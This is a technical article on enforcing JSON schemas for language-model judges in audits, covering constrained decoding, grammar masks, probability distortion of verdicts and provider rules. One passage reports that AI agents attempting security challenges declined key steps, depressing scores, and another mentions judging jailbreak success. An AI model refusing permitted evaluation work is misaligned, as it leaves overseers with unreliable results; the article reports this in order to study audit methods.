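# Strict JSON schemas for language-model judges: what fixed output fields guarantee in an audit and what they do not

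## What is a language-model judge, and why fix the fields of its answer?

A language model is a program, trained on a very large body of text, that continues whatever text it receives. A language-model judge is a language model used to assess a text, an answer or another model's behaviour. Researchers adopted such judges because human assessment is slow and expensive, and because older automatic measures, which mostly count overlapping words, miss much of what makes an answer good. In many projects, the judge must now reply with a small record of named fields, and software enforces this format while the model writes. The fixed format makes replies easy to process, but it is less clear how much it improves their reliability.

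### Labels, scores and comparisons

Some judges assign a label. The fact-checking judge in *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) receives a claim with some evidence and picks SUPPORTS, REFUTES, NOT_ENOUGH_INFO or CONFLICTING.

Other judges give a score. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), three models mark essays from the Thai bar exam alongside human examiners. On one answer, the humans gave 1, 7 and 8 marks, and the models gave 5.5, 6 and 5.5. Two markers can find the same fault but disagree about how many marks to deduct. One model's written justification included the harshest examiner's criticism that the answer failed to cite the decisive provision, but the model gave 5.5 where the examiner gave 1.

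A judge can also compare two answers. *Inject or Navigate?* (2026) uses one to compare two methods of answering questions about legal documents. The judge receives both answers with a verified reference answer and picks the better one or declares a tie. It does this twice, with the positions swapped, and an answer wins only if the judge picks it both times. One author then checked 15 verdicts by hand and found nine clearly correct, four debatable and two likely wrong.

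Scoring answers separately and comparing them directly can give inconsistent results. Li, Dong and colleagues (2024) point out in their survey *LLMs-as-Judges* that a judge may score one answer 5 and another 4, then fail to prefer the first when it sees the two together. They also explain that a judge needs criteria as well as the item itself, and in many cases a reference to check against. The judge returns a result, often with an explanation.

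A judging task becomes an audit task when it applies a stated standard to many items and other people will rely on the results. A teacher who asks a model for a second opinion on one essay is not running an audit. *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) describes an audit that starts from 400 runs in which AI agents attempted security challenges. The paper was written by evaluators from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), its US counterpart, the evaluation group METR and elsewhere. Scores in the runs were oddly low, and some agents turned out to have declined to carry out key steps. A search for the words "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry" found a few of these cases but missed others, because models word their refusals in many ways. A language-model judge is appealing here because it can read the whole record and answer a question about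 it.

### Why auditors want fields

Without a fixed output format, a language-model judge answers in prose, and somebody then has to work out which way it decided. *SLMJury* (2026) does this with a program that searches each reply in six stages. It looks first for a boxed CORRECT or INCORRECT, then for one in bold, then for phrases such as "the answer is", and so on. The last stage takes whichever of "correct" and "incorrect" occurs last anywhere in the text. It would record "this is incorrect, though the method was correct" as "correct", and the error would look like any other data point. If all six stages find nothing, the item has no verdict.

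With fixed fields, an auditor doesn't have to guess how to classify a judge's answers. Dubois and colleagues describe log analysis as turning unstructured records into structured data, with flags, counts and categories that can go into a statistical analysis. If every reply has a field called `verdict` that can hold only three values, an auditor can count how often each value occurs. The auditor can also run the same judge next month, or a different judge today, and compare the two sets of verdicts item by item. An auditor can't reliably make that comparison if one run produced "mostly supported" and the other "partly backed up".

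Fixed fields also make a judge's labels easier to trace. Meridian Labs' *LLM Scanner* documents a judging tool in Inspect Scout, software that Meridian Labs built with UK AISI. The tool stores the judge's label in its own column of the results database, so a reviewer can filter on it. The standard prompt also instructs the judge to cite the numbered messages its explanation refers to, so the reviewer can trace a suspicious label to specific messages in the transcript.

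A verdict can be traced back to the judge's reply only if someone keeps the text of that reply. In *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations* (2026), all 9,060 stored judge verdicts came from a JSON verdict field, and the fallback search through free text was never needed. However, the project kept only digests of the raw replies. A digest is a short fingerprint that can confirm whether a copy is genuine, but nobody can recover the text from it. Readers can therefore count the verdicts but cannot check a doubtful one against the judge's full reply.

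### JSON, and a schema for checking claims

JSON is a plain-text format for exchanging data. Its main building block is the object: a pair of braces around a list of named fields, each with a value. JSON Schema is a language for describing which objects are acceptable, and a handful of its keywords do most of the work for a judge:

- `type` fixes what sort of value a field holds, such as a string (any text) or an integer.
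- `enum` lists the only values a field may take.
- `required` names the fields that must be present.
- `additionalProperties`, when set to `false`, forbids every field that the schema does not list.

People tend to assume the last two come for free. They don't. Under the default rules in JSON Schema's *object*, the project's reference page on objects, a listed field may be missing and an unlisted one may appear, so an empty pair of braces satisfies a schema that merely lists its fields. (The language itself is still moving. IETF's *JSON Schema* (2026), a draft lodged with the internet's main standards body, is by its own account not ready to replace the versions in wide use.)

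One example will serve from here on. A judge checks whether a passage cited in a report supports the claim that cites it. It copies out the words that matter, explains itself briefly, gives a verdict and states how sure it is. *Supported* means that the passage backs the claim. *Unsupported* means that it contradicts the claim or has nothing to back it with, and *unclear* is for passages that a careful reader could take either way. The schema reads:

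```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "evidence_quote": {
      "type": "string",
      "description": "Words copied from the passage; empty if none bear on the claim"
    },
    "explanation": {
      "type": "string",
      "description": "One or two sentences linking the quote to the verdict"
    },
    "verdict": {
      "type": "string",
      "enum": ["supported", "unsupported", "unclear"]
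    },
    "confidence": {
      "type": "integer",
      "description": "How sure the judge is of the verdict, from 0 to 100"
    }
  },
  "required": ["evidence_quote", "explanation", "verdict", "confidence"],
  "additionalProperties": false
}
```

Suppose a report claims that most nurses work night shifts, and cites a survey in which "46 per cent of nurses had worked a night shift in the past month". A valid output, meaning one that parses as JSON and satisfies the schema, would be:

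```json
{
  "evidence_quote": "46 per cent of nurses had worked a night shift in the past month",
  "explanation": "The claim says most nurses, but the passage gives a share below half.",
  "verdict": "unsupported",
  "confidence": 94
}
```

The schema states the range of `confidence` only in the field's description, which doesn't restrict the value, so 250 would also be valid. JSON Schema can set a range with the keywords `minimum` and `maximum`, but not every provider supports them. OpenAI, the company behind the GPT models, supports both. Anthropic's *Structured outputs*, the developer guide for the Claude models, lists them as unsupported, and a request that contains them returns an error. The schema above leaves them out to avoid this error, so the auditor's own code has to check the range. Anthropic also warns that a field asking for step-by-step reasoning may cause the model to refuse,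 so the explanation is kept short.

### Tokens and sampling

How software can enforce a schema depends on how a language model generates text. The model works in tokens, pieces of text that may be whole words, parts of words or punctuation marks. At each step, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The system picks one and adds it to the text, and the model then computes new probabilities for the next token.

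Tokens match words only loosely. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) reads a judge's YES or NO directly from the probabilities at the point where the verdict appears, which means deciding which tokens count as a NO. In the vocabulary of Gemma 3, a Google model, a naive rule that accepts anything beginning with those two letters catches 765 tokens, " November" among them. (In that study a stricter rule led to the same conclusions.)

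A language model usually chooses each token by sampling, which means drawing at random according to the tokens' probabilities. Say the judge in the example is about to write its verdict and gives 0.70 to *unsupported*, 0.20 to *unclear* and 0.10 to *supported*, treating each word as one token for simplicity. Given the same passage repeatedly, it would answer *supported* about one time in ten. The temperature setting changes these probabilities by raising each to the power of one over the temperature, then rescaling the results to add up to 1. A temperature of 1 leaves them unchanged, while 0.5 makes them roughly 0.91, 0.07 and 0.02. At 0, by convention, the model always picks the most probable token. A caller who sets no temperature gets the provider's default sampling settings.

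### Three levels of control

Asking for JSON in the prompt is the weakest way to get it. The prompt in *Cherry-pick Override* includes the instruction "VALID JSON ONLY", shows the fields and rules out any text around the object. A capable model will mostly comply, but the prompt doesn't guarantee that it will. Anthropic lists broken syntax, missing fields and values of the wrong type among the errors that can still occur with careful prompting.

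With JSON mode, an API setting, the provider promises output that a program can parse, but not which fields it will contain. For the nurses claim, `{"result": "looks doubtful"}` would be valid. The prompt must still ask for JSON. OpenAI warns that without an explicit instruction to write JSON, the model may produce blank space until it hits the token limit, and its API rejects requests that don't contain the word "JSON".

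With strict decoding, also called constrained decoding, the caller sends the schema with the request, and at each step the system sets the probability of any token that would break the schema to zero. OpenAI and Anthropic both offer this as structured outputs. Both list exceptions, mainly refusals, where the model declines the task, and truncation, where the output hits the token limit before the object is complete. Both require `additionalProperties` to be false. OpenAI also requires every field to be marked as required, while Anthropic allows some optional fields. The claim-checking schema meets both companies' rules.

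Strict decoding enforces the schema as written, though, and the schema may say less than its author had in mind.

### A published schema with a loose verdict

Chen, Moreira and colleagues (2025), in *MedBrowseComp*, built a benchmark of more than 1,000 medical questions that AI systems answer by searching the web. The judge, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini, compares each answer with the known correct one. Chen and colleagues published its schema as a Python class. Without the descriptions of the first two fields, it comes to this:

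```python
class JudgeOutput(BaseModel):
    extracted_final_answer: str
    reasoning: str
    correct: str = Field(description="Must be 'yes' or 'no'.")
```

The verdict field, `correct`, has type `str`, so it accepts any text. The restriction to yes or no is in the field's description. The judge ran through OpenAI's structured outputs, which enforced the three text fields but did not limit the verdict to two values. "Yes", "partially" and an empty string would all have been valid, and a script that counts exact matches of "yes" would have marked all three as wrong answers. The judge most likely wrote a plain yes or no nearly every time, since the grading prompt also asked for it, but that relies on the model following instructions, the weakest of the three kinds of control. The schema can be fixed by changing one line. A similar judge in Meridian Labs' documentation has a verdict field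 that allows only YES, NO and UNSURE.

Chen and colleagues adapted their judge from the one in *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), a benchmark of expert-level questions. That earlier judge, OpenAI's o3-mini, also ran with strict decoding. Its output had a fourth field, `confidence`, for the confidence stated by the answering model, not the judge's own. The judge is instructed to enter 100 if the answer states none. A reader who did not know this would mistake a missing value for complete certainty. Because o3-mini runs only at temperature 1, chance still affected what the judge wrote in the fixed fields.

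### Two separate questions

If the judge in the nurses example had returned the same quote with the verdict *supported* and a confidence of 94, its output would still have been valid under the schema, but the verdict would have been wrong, because 46 per cent is not most. A plain sentence saying that the passage does not back the claim would have been correct, but it would have failed the schema.

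An audit has to check whether each reply fits the schema and whether its judgement is right. A program can check the first without seeing the passage, but for the second somebody has to go back to the passage and apply the standard. In Chen and colleagues' case, two people did so for a subset of 50 questions. They agreed with each other on every question and with the judge 98 per cent of the time. UK AISI's *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout* makes checking a subset of the results against a ground truth a standard step. One annotator is enough for a question like whether some code is valid, but deciding whether an output was harmful may take several, because people disagree about that.

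## How does strict decoding force the fields to appear?

Strict decoding adds a check to the ordinary loop of text generation. Before the judge writes anything, the system compiles the schema into a grammar, a set of rules that describes every text the schema permits. It then repeats four steps until the object is complete. It works out which tokens the grammar allows next, sets the probability of all the others to zero (the mask), scales up the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1, and draws one token. In simplified code:

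```python
grammar = compile_schema(schema)
output = []
while True:
    probs = model(prompt + output)           # one probability per token
    allowed = grammar.allowed_next(output)
    probs = keep_only(probs, allowed)        # the mask: all others become 0
    probs = probs / sum(probs)               # rescale to add up to 1
    token = draw(probs)
    if token == END:
        break
    output.append(token)
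```

None of this alters the model itself. The software intervenes only between the model's probabilities and the draw.

### From schema to grammar

For the claim-checking schema, the grammar looks roughly like this, with a vertical bar for "or":

```
object:   "{" "\"evidence_quote\"" ":" STRING ","
              "\"explanation\""    ":" STRING ","
              "\"verdict\""        ":" VERDICT ","
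              "\"confidence\""     ":" INTEGER "}"
VERDICT:  "\"supported\"" | "\"unsupported\"" | "\"unclear\""
STRING:   quotation mark, any run of characters, quotation mark
INTEGER:  optional minus sign, then digits
```

Compilation takes time, so providers compile a schema once and store the result. At launch, a typical schema took under ten seconds on its first request and a complex one up to a minute, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024). Anthropic keeps a compiled grammar for 24 hours after its last use. Changing only a field's description doesn't trigger a new compilation, because descriptions aren't part of the grammar. This is also why the medical judge's instruction "Must be 'yes' or 'no'" did not restrict its verdict. Besides applying the mask, Anthropic adds a prompt that explains the expected format to the model.

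### The mask and the rescaling

Strict decoding allows a token if the text so far, with that token added, can still grow into a valid object. *Automata-Based Steering of Large Language Models for Diverse Structured Generation* (2025) expresses this with live and dead states. A state is a position in the grammar. It is live if some path leads from it to a finished text, and dead if none does. The decoder allows every token that leads to a live state, however unlikely the model is to follow a path from there to a finished text.

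The model's raw output is a score for each token, which a standard formula converts into probabilities. The engine (the software that computes the mask) sets the scores of forbidden tokens to minus infinity, which makes their probabilities zero. Dong, Ruan and colleagues (2024) note in *XGrammar* that the valid tokens keep their probabilities relative to one another. Suppose the judge is about to begin its output and assigns a probability of 0.60 to a token made of a brace and a quotation mark, 0.10 to a bare brace and 0.30 to "The". The mask removes "The", and the other two probabilities rise to about 0.86 and 0.14, keeping their ratio of six to one.

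### Tracing the claim check

Here is the nurses example again, piece by piece:

| Position | What the grammar allows next | Forced or chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Start | `{"evidence_quote":"` | Forced |
| Inside the quote | Almost any text, or a closing quotation mark | Model chooses |
| After the quote | `,"explanation":"` | Forced |
| Inside the explanation | Almost any text, or a closing quotation mark | Model chooses |
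| After the explanation | `,"verdict":"` | Forced |
| Start of the verdict | `supported`, `unsupported` or `unclear` | Model chooses among three |
| After the label | `","confidence":` | Forced |
| Start of the number | A digit or a minus sign | Model chooses |
| After `94` | Another digit, or `}` | Model chooses |
| After `}` | End of output | Forced |

Strict decoding forces the text of the fields to appear, but that text can often be split into tokens in more than one way. LLGuidance's *llg go brrr*, an account of one widely used engine by its developers, shows the tokens a Llama model would normally use to write a small JSON object. The opening brace and quotation mark form a single token, as do the quotation mark, colon and quotation mark between a field's name and its value. An engine has to allow such tokens. *Guiding LLMs The Right Way* calls them bridge tokens because they span several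 elements of the grammar, and found that a naive mask that ignores them pushes the model to use tokens it would otherwise have been very unlikely to choose. Depending on the engine, the model may also choose the spaces and line breaks between fields.

The model doesn't need to generate text that the schema already determines. LMSYS's *Fast JSON Decoding for Local LLMs with Compressed Finite State Machine* (2024) describes a method that splits a schema into fixed and open parts and feeds each fixed part to the model several tokens at a time. Skipping generation steps in this way can make strict decoding faster than free generation. In *Generating Structured Outputs from Language Models* (2025), a benchmark of decoding engines, the Guidance library took a median of 6.4 milliseconds per token on one set of schemas, compared with 15.4 for the same model without a schema.

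Inside a string, the mask rules out few tokens. LLGuidance's developers counted about two million masks and found that 45 per cent allowed at most 2 per cent of the vocabulary, while 54 per cent allowed at least 85 per cent of it. The judge is therefore tightly constrained at some tokens and nearly free at others, including those in the evidence quote. The grammar doesn't compare the quote with the passage, so an invented quotation passes as easily as a real one. The model also controls when the string ends, so a long explanation can reach the token limit before the verdict appears.

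The grammar has no range for `confidence` either, which is why another digit may follow `94`.

### What `required` and `additionalProperties` do to the mask

Strict decoding enforces the keyword `required` by masking any token that would skip a required field. Once the explanation has ended, the grammar allows only the comma that leads to `verdict`. If the schema made `verdict` optional, the grammar would also allow `confidence` to come next, and if it made both optional, the closing brace would be allowed too. The mask also blocks the token that ends the output until the last brace is in place. The judge therefore cannot end its output without a verdict, and any probability it gave to stopping goes to the tokens that continue the object.

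Setting `additionalProperties` to `false` limits the output to the field names in the schema. After the confidence value, a comma would start a fifth field, so the engine blocks it. Engines have differed in what they allow when the setting is missing. Debian's *llguidance.md*, a copy of the notes on using LLGuidance within the llama.cpp program, says that LLGuidance follows the JSON Schema default and permits extra fields, whereas llama.cpp's own grammars did not. The same schema could therefore allow a fifth field in one engine but not the other, unless it explicitly sets `additionalProperties` to `false`.

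In Anthropic's implementation, an object whose schema lists no fields can only come back empty (`{}`). This is a problem for schemas that need open-ended fields, such as one score per criterion when the criteria aren't known in advance. Anthropic recommends using a list of name-and-value pairs instead.

Optional fields also make the grammar bigger. Anthropic estimates that each one roughly doubles part of the grammar's state space, and it allows at most 24 per request. A judge's schema rarely needs any, because a required string field like `evidence_quote` can be left empty when there is nothing to report.

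### Finite-state machines and context-free grammars

A finite-state machine is the simplest device that can keep track of a position in a grammar. It has a fixed number of states and moves between them as it reads text one character at a time. Its only memory is its current state. Willard and Louf (2023) illustrate masking in *Efficient Guided Generation for Large Language Models* with a machine for decimal numbers and a toy vocabulary of five tokens: "A", ".", "42", ".2" and "1". At the start, the mask removes only "A". If the model draws ".2", the machine moves to a state that means "past the decimal point", where the mask also removes "." and ".2" because a number can't have two decimal points. That leaves "42" and "1". If the model draws "1" instead, the mask still removes only "A".

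A finite-state machine is enough for the claim-checking schema, because that schema has four fields at one level and ends after the fourth. A recursive schema, which contains itself, needs a more powerful machine. For example, a judge might break each claim into sub-claims, each with its own verdict and sub-claims, to any depth. The output must close every brace it opens, but a machine with a fixed number of states can only track nesting to a fixed depth.

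Context-free grammars can describe recursive structures because their rules can refer to themselves. A pushdown automaton, which is a finite-state machine with a stack, can recognize these structures. It puts a marker on the stack when it enters a nested object. When the object closes, it removes the marker and resumes where it left the outer object. OpenAI said it uses context-free grammars because they can handle recursion, and gave the example of a web page whose elements contain further elements. Anthropic, however, rejects recursive schemas.

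### From Outlines to current engines

Early engines were slow because they tested every token in the vocabulary at every step, and even GPT-2 had 50,257 tokens. Willard and Louf saw that with a finite-state machine, the allowed tokens depend only on the current state. A program can therefore work out the allowed tokens for every state in advance and store them in an index, which the engine consults during generation. They released the method in the open-source library Outlines and sketched how to extend the index to pushdown automata.

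The extension is difficult because a stack can grow without limit, so nobody can list every possible stack beforehand. Dong and colleagues addressed this by dividing the tokens into two groups. The validity of most tokens depends only on the top of the stack, so XGrammar computes it in advance. The rest run past the end of the current rule, so checking them requires the full stack. For example, a token made of a quotation mark and a brace closes a string and then an object, and whether the brace is legal depends on what surrounds the string. With a general JSON grammar and Llama 3.1's vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, only 1,134 tokens needed the full stack, and a further refinement cut that to 120.

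LLGuidance, developed at Microsoft Research, prepares almost nothing in advance. It arranges the vocabulary as a tree in which tokens with the same opening characters share a branch, so it can rule out a whole branch when one character is illegal. Computing a mask takes about 50 microseconds on average, and the CPU can do it while the GPU computes the model's next probabilities. According to its developers, OpenAI had switched to LLGuidance by May 2025.

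Compile times differ widely between engines. In *Generating Structured Outputs from Language Models*, Outlines took a median of 3.5 to 8 seconds to compile a schema, depending on the schema collection, while Guidance took a hundredth of a second or less. *Flexible and Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding* (Park, Zhou and D'Antoni, 2025) reports preprocessing 17.71 times faster than existing approaches. Agents have made slow compilation a bigger problem, because an agent may have dozens of tools, each with its own schema. *XGrammar-2* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2026) builds masks only for the states that generation reaches, reuses pieces that grammars share, and compiles more than six times faster than earlier engines.

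An audit that runs ten thousand items through one schema compiles the schema only once, so differences in speed between engines matter less for a judge than for an agent. Whether the engines compute the same set of allowed tokens matters more. Exact engines do, for any schema they fully support, but some engines take shortcuts. Li, Dong and colleagues (2026) point out in *Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Parser Stack Classification* that the SynCode engine gains speed by letting certain invalid tokens through. Their own method keeps the exact set and finds the whole mask with a single check of the stack, up to 30 times faster than the baselines on JSON with a schema.

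### What rescaling does to the probabilities

Rescaling divides each allowed token's probability by the total for all the allowed tokens. Call that total the allowed mass, Z. In the example of the opening brace, Z was 0.70. An output's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, arrive at this formula for any valid output:

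```
P_strict(output) = P(output) / (Z1 × Z2 × ... × Zn)
```

P is the output's probability without the mask, and Z1 to Zn are the total probabilities of the allowed tokens at each step along that output. Invalid outputs get probability zero. Since no Z exceeds 1, masking never makes a valid output less probable, and Nguyen and colleagues use this to argue that a mask need not reduce accuracy.

Most people probably imagine something else, namely that strict decoding gives the model's own distribution with the invalid outputs struck out. That would be the conditional distribution:

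```
P_conditional(output) = P(output) / (total P of all valid outputs)
```

Here the divisor is the same for every output, so if one valid output is four times as likely as another under the free model, it stays four times as likely. *AdapTrack* (2025) defines a faithful method as one that preserves these ratios. Under strict decoding the divisor depends on the path, so the less likely of two valid outputs can become the more likely one if their paths met different masks. *Future Validity is the Missing Statistic* (2026) finds the same distortion in speculative decoding, which speeds up generation by drafting several tokens ahead and then verifying them.

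The two formulas agree if the model puts all its probability on valid outputs, because every Z is then 1. Forcing the opening brace doesn't create a gap either, even if the model gives "The" a much higher probability, because every valid output starts with the same brace and gets the same correction. The formulas differ when valid outputs diverge at some token and one of the choices leads mostly to text that the schema forbids.

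### A verdict that flips

In a hypothetical case, an auditor who wants decisive answers removes *unclear* from the schema, leaving *supported* and *unsupported*. Without constrained decoding, the model would have labeled one item *unclear* with probability 0.50, *supported* with 0.40 and *unsupported* with 0.10. In this example, "supported" is a single token, and "unclear" and "unsupported" both begin with the token "un".

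At the first token, the model assigns 0.60 to "un" (0.50 for *unclear* plus 0.10 for *unsupported*) and 0.40 to "supported". The mask allows both tokens, since "un" can still become *unsupported*, so Z is 1. If the decoder samples "un", the model then assigns 0.50/0.60, or about 0.83, to "clear" and about 0.17 to "supported". The mask removes "clear", which raises the probability of "supported" from 0.17 to 1.

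By the formula, *unsupported* gets 0.10 divided by (1 × 1/6), which is 0.60, and *supported* gets 0.40 divided by 1. Compare this with a program that lets the model write freely, discards any reply outside the two labels, and tries again:

| | supported | unsupported | unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free model | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Strict decoding, two labels | 0.40 | 0.60 | not allowed |
| Reject and retry, two labels | 0.80 | 0.20 | not allowed |

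Without the constraint, the model gave *supported* four times the probability of *unsupported*. Strict decoding makes *unsupported* the more likely label. It moves all of the 0.50 probability on *unclear* to *unsupported*, only because the two words start with the same letters. Reject and retry instead splits the 0.50 four to one in favour of *supported*, which keeps the model's original ratio.

At temperature 0 the result is worse. The system always picks "un", because 0.60 is higher than 0.40, so the judge answers *unsupported* on every run. The output is valid JSON, but it does not show that the model's most likely answer was a different word.

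### Grammar-aligned decoding

Park, Wang and colleagues (2024) identified this distortion in *Grammar-Aligned Decoding*, the name they also gave to the problem of avoiding it. They asked Mixtral, an open model, for a binary string that ends in 1, and it complied about 90 per cent of the time. They then imposed a grammar that accepts any five-digit binary string starting with 1 but only 00000 among those starting with 0. Compliance fell to 30 per cent. The model was about equally likely to start with 0 or 1, and whenever it started with 0, the mask forced it to produce 00000, which ends in the wrong digit.

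The exact remedy is to weight each token by the chance that the free model, having written it, would go on to finish a valid output. Park and colleagues call that chance the expected future grammaticality, and write it c:

```
P(next token | valid output)  ∝  P(next token) × c(text so far + next token)
```

The sign in the middle means "proportional to". A mask is a crude version of this formula that rounds c up to 1 whenever it is above zero. In the invented example, c is 1 after "supported" but only 1/6 after "un". The weights are therefore 0.40 × 1 = 0.40 and 0.60 × 1/6 = 0.10, which rescale to 0.80 and 0.20. *Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) derives the same rule from the theory of random processes. Its version multiplies the token's probability by the chance of ending with a valid output after the token, then divides by that chance before the token.

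For two short labels, c is easy to calculate. For an object with free-text fields, calculating c means summing over every way the model might continue. Nobody can do that exactly, so various methods approximate it.

Reject and retry needs no estimate of c. *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) notes that the accepted outputs follow the conditional distribution correctly, but that there is no limit on how many outputs the program must discard first. In the invented case, it needs two attempts on average. Many audit scripts already do something similar when they ask for JSON, check it and retry, and their accepted outputs follow the same distribution as long as each retry starts from the same prompt. A script that gives up after three attempts would leave one run in eight without a verdict here, and across an audit the missing verdicts would be concentrated among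 the items where the model leans towards *unclear*.

Park and colleagues' algorithm, ASAp, starts with ordinary masking, records how much probability led to dead ends in each sample, and lowers its estimates of c accordingly. Its output approaches the right distribution as it draws more samples. *Constrained Adaptive Rejection Sampling* (2025) also records dead ends, but it draws each sample by rejection, so even the first sample follows that distribution exactly. *GrammarRL* (2026) keeps the mask and trains the model under it, with rewards for good complete outputs.

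The most practical repair so far may be SHIM, which Özgü, Wu and colleagues present in *The Parser Already Knows* (2026). They draw 1,000 unconstrained outputs per grammar, record which are valid, and train a small model to predict c from the engine's current position and the candidate token. On 14 grammars for logical formulas, SHIM's output distribution was on average four to five times closer to the conditional distribution than plain masking's, by a standard distance measure, and each output took at most 1.25 times as long. ASAp, capped at 100 samples per grammar because it takes so much computation, ended up further from the target than plain masking. SHIM's results on database queries were less consistent, and masking still did better on one of the four. Özgü and colleagues did not test SHIM on judges. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic mentions such a correction in describing its service,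 so an auditor who uses a commercial API should assume plain masking.

### Labels that avoid the problem

The auditor can prevent the flip by choosing different labels. Suppose the two labels were *supported* and *rejected*, with the same probabilities of 0.40 and 0.10. The model would still put 0.50 on *unclear*, but the mask would remove the "un" token at the first step because no permitted label starts with it. Z would be 0.50 for both labels, and their final probabilities would be 0.80 and 0.20, the same as with reject and retry. Few auditors know how a given model splits words into tokens, but labels with different first letters are a safe choice because they can't share a first token that contains any part of the word.

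The label must also begin differently from answers that the schema leaves out but the model might otherwise give. Renaming *unsupported* to *not_supported* would remove the overlap with "unclear" but create one with "not enough information".

Restoring *unclear* to the schema helps more than giving the labels distinct first letters. With all three labels allowed, the mask removes nothing in this case, so the verdicts have the same probabilities as in the free model, 0.50 for *unclear*, 0.40 for *supported* and 0.10 for the third label. With distinct first letters but no *unclear* label, the judge would have returned *supported* four times out of five, even though the model's most likely answer was that the passage doesn't settle the matter.

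## How often does a judge's output match the schema, with and without strict decoding?

When a prompt asks a judge for JSON but nothing enforces the format, the share of unusable replies can be close to zero or as high as a third. The rate depends partly on the model and partly on how closely a reply must match the expected format for the auditor's program to read it. Strict decoding removes most of these failures, but those that remain are more likely to fall on particular kinds of item.

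### Judges that are only asked for JSON

Biskupski and Kleber (2026), in *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems*, published a broad comparison in March 2026. They tried 37 conversational models as judges, from tiny open models up to GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all of them old by now. The first test ignored whether verdicts were right and looked only at their format. It used 15 items about damage to a brand's reputation, a topic bland enough that no model was likely to refuse. The temperature was 0.5, to let the replies vary. The judges had to produce four formats:

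- an explanation with the verdict at the very end
- a verdict in double square brackets, anywhere in the reply
- a valid JSON object, with other text allowed around it
- a JSON object and nothing else

Models with at least 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) reliably used the brackets and included a JSON object somewhere in the reply, but only a few consistently returned the object alone. Asking for the verdict at the end also gave inconsistent results, which is a little surprising because it seems like the easiest of the four requests.

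For the rest of the study, Biskupski and Kleber allowed text around the JSON and kept only models that produced a valid object in at least 90 per cent of replies. That left 30 of the 37 models. The cut-off removed nearly all the models with 1.5 billion parameters or fewer, plus one with 3 billion. The filter is crude because there were only 15 items. If each model answered each item once, two failures were enough to exclude it.

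Biskupski and Kleber also made an exception for Gemini 1.5 Pro, which left out closing brackets and put stray spaces inside field names and verdicts. They didn't want to lose a leading model so early, so they kept it and changed their parser to tolerate those errors. That was reasonable, but it means a compliance rate depends on the parser as well as the model, so replies that pass in one project can fail in another.

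Twelve judges reached the main test, which had 534 items in eight categories. Most of them formatted 98 to 100 per cent of their replies correctly, but the failures were concentrated in the category that asked whether a jailbreak, a prompt meant to trick a model into breaking its rules, had succeeded. With the longest of the three judging prompts, models of up to 32 billion parameters commonly formatted only 74 to 85 per cent of their replies in that category correctly. The category has 34 items, so this left roughly five to nine verdicts missing per model.

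Some replies parsed perfectly and were still unusable. Where the prompt allowed *similar* or *not_similar*, three models sometimes answered *somewhat_similar*.

The lowest and highest rates come from two later studies. In *LLM Judges Have Dark Current*, Usami, Hara and colleagues (2026) rejected 211 of 612 replies from one judge because it had wrapped its JSON in code fences, the rows of backticks that mark a block of code. In *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026) used a GPT-5.4 judge whose prompt asked for JSON only, and its output matched the schema in at least 99.99 per cent of 486,620 calls.

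Two extra lines of code to strip the fences would probably have made most of the 211 parseable. But Usami and colleagues had finalized their parser before the run, and loosening it afterwards would have meant changing the rules once the results were in. It is better to decide before an audit starts which deviations the parser should accept.

### What the three large providers accept

Strict decoding makes code fences and invented labels impossible if the schema lists the allowed labels and the provider accepts the schema. Each provider supports a different subset of JSON Schema. The table gives the rules from OpenAI's guide as of August 2026 and from Anthropic's and Google's (Gemini) guides as of October 2026.

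| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must all fields be required? | Yes | No, up to 24 may be optional | No |
| `additionalProperties` | Must be `false` | Must be `false` | `true`, `false` or a schema for the extra fields |
| Nullable fields | Yes | Yes, but at most 16 fields may allow more than one type | Yes |
| Numeric ranges | Yes, except on fine-tuned models | No | Yes |
| Text patterns | Yes, except on fine-tuned models | Simple ones only | Not among the supported keywords |
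| Field order in the output | Same as in the schema | Required fields first, then optional ones | Schema rules don't specify one |
| Size limits | 5,000 fields, 10 levels of nesting, 1,000 `enum` values | A cap on the compiled grammar, and 180 seconds to compile it | No figures; very large or deeply nested schemas may fail |

The claim-checking schema satisfies all three. Trouble starts when somebody edits it or moves it to another provider.

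The schema leaves out the range for `confidence` because Anthropic's API would reject it. A request that includes the range does go through if the auditor uses one of the company's helper libraries. Most of these libraries move the range from the schema into the field's description before sending the request. Some then check the reply against the original range, but at least one, a TypeScript helper for plain JSON schemas, does not. An auditor who used it could include a range in the schema, get no error, and still receive a confidence of 250.

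Field order also matters because a judge writes its fields one after another, so an explanation can influence the verdict only if it comes before it. If the auditor makes `explanation` optional under Anthropic's rules, the output order becomes quote, verdict, confidence, explanation, even though the schema file still lists the explanation second.

A required field can still let a judge record that there is nothing to report if its type is a union of, say, integer and `null`. With such a field, the judge in *Humanity's Last Exam* could have entered `null` instead of 100 when the answering model stated no confidence.

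Providers also change these rules. Anthropic has renamed the parameter that carries the schema since the feature's November 2025 beta, and a script that uses the old name without the beta setting now gets an error. A provider could also start or stop enforcing a keyword without causing an error, so auditors who plan to repeat an audit should record the date, model version and library version with the results.

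### What the caller sees when strict decoding fails

OpenAI says its structured outputs always follow the schema, and Anthropic calls its own "always valid", but both companies list exceptions. An audit script has to recognize each one, and they look quite different from one another.

When an OpenAI model refuses for safety reasons, the response puts the refusal in a separate `refusal` field in the older interface, or in a content item of that type in the newer one. Anthropic's response gives `refusal` as the stop reason, and the text may not fit the schema because the refusal message takes precedence. The response still has status code 200, which normally means success, and Anthropic charges for the tokens. A script that checks only for failed requests will therefore count a refusal as a completed call.

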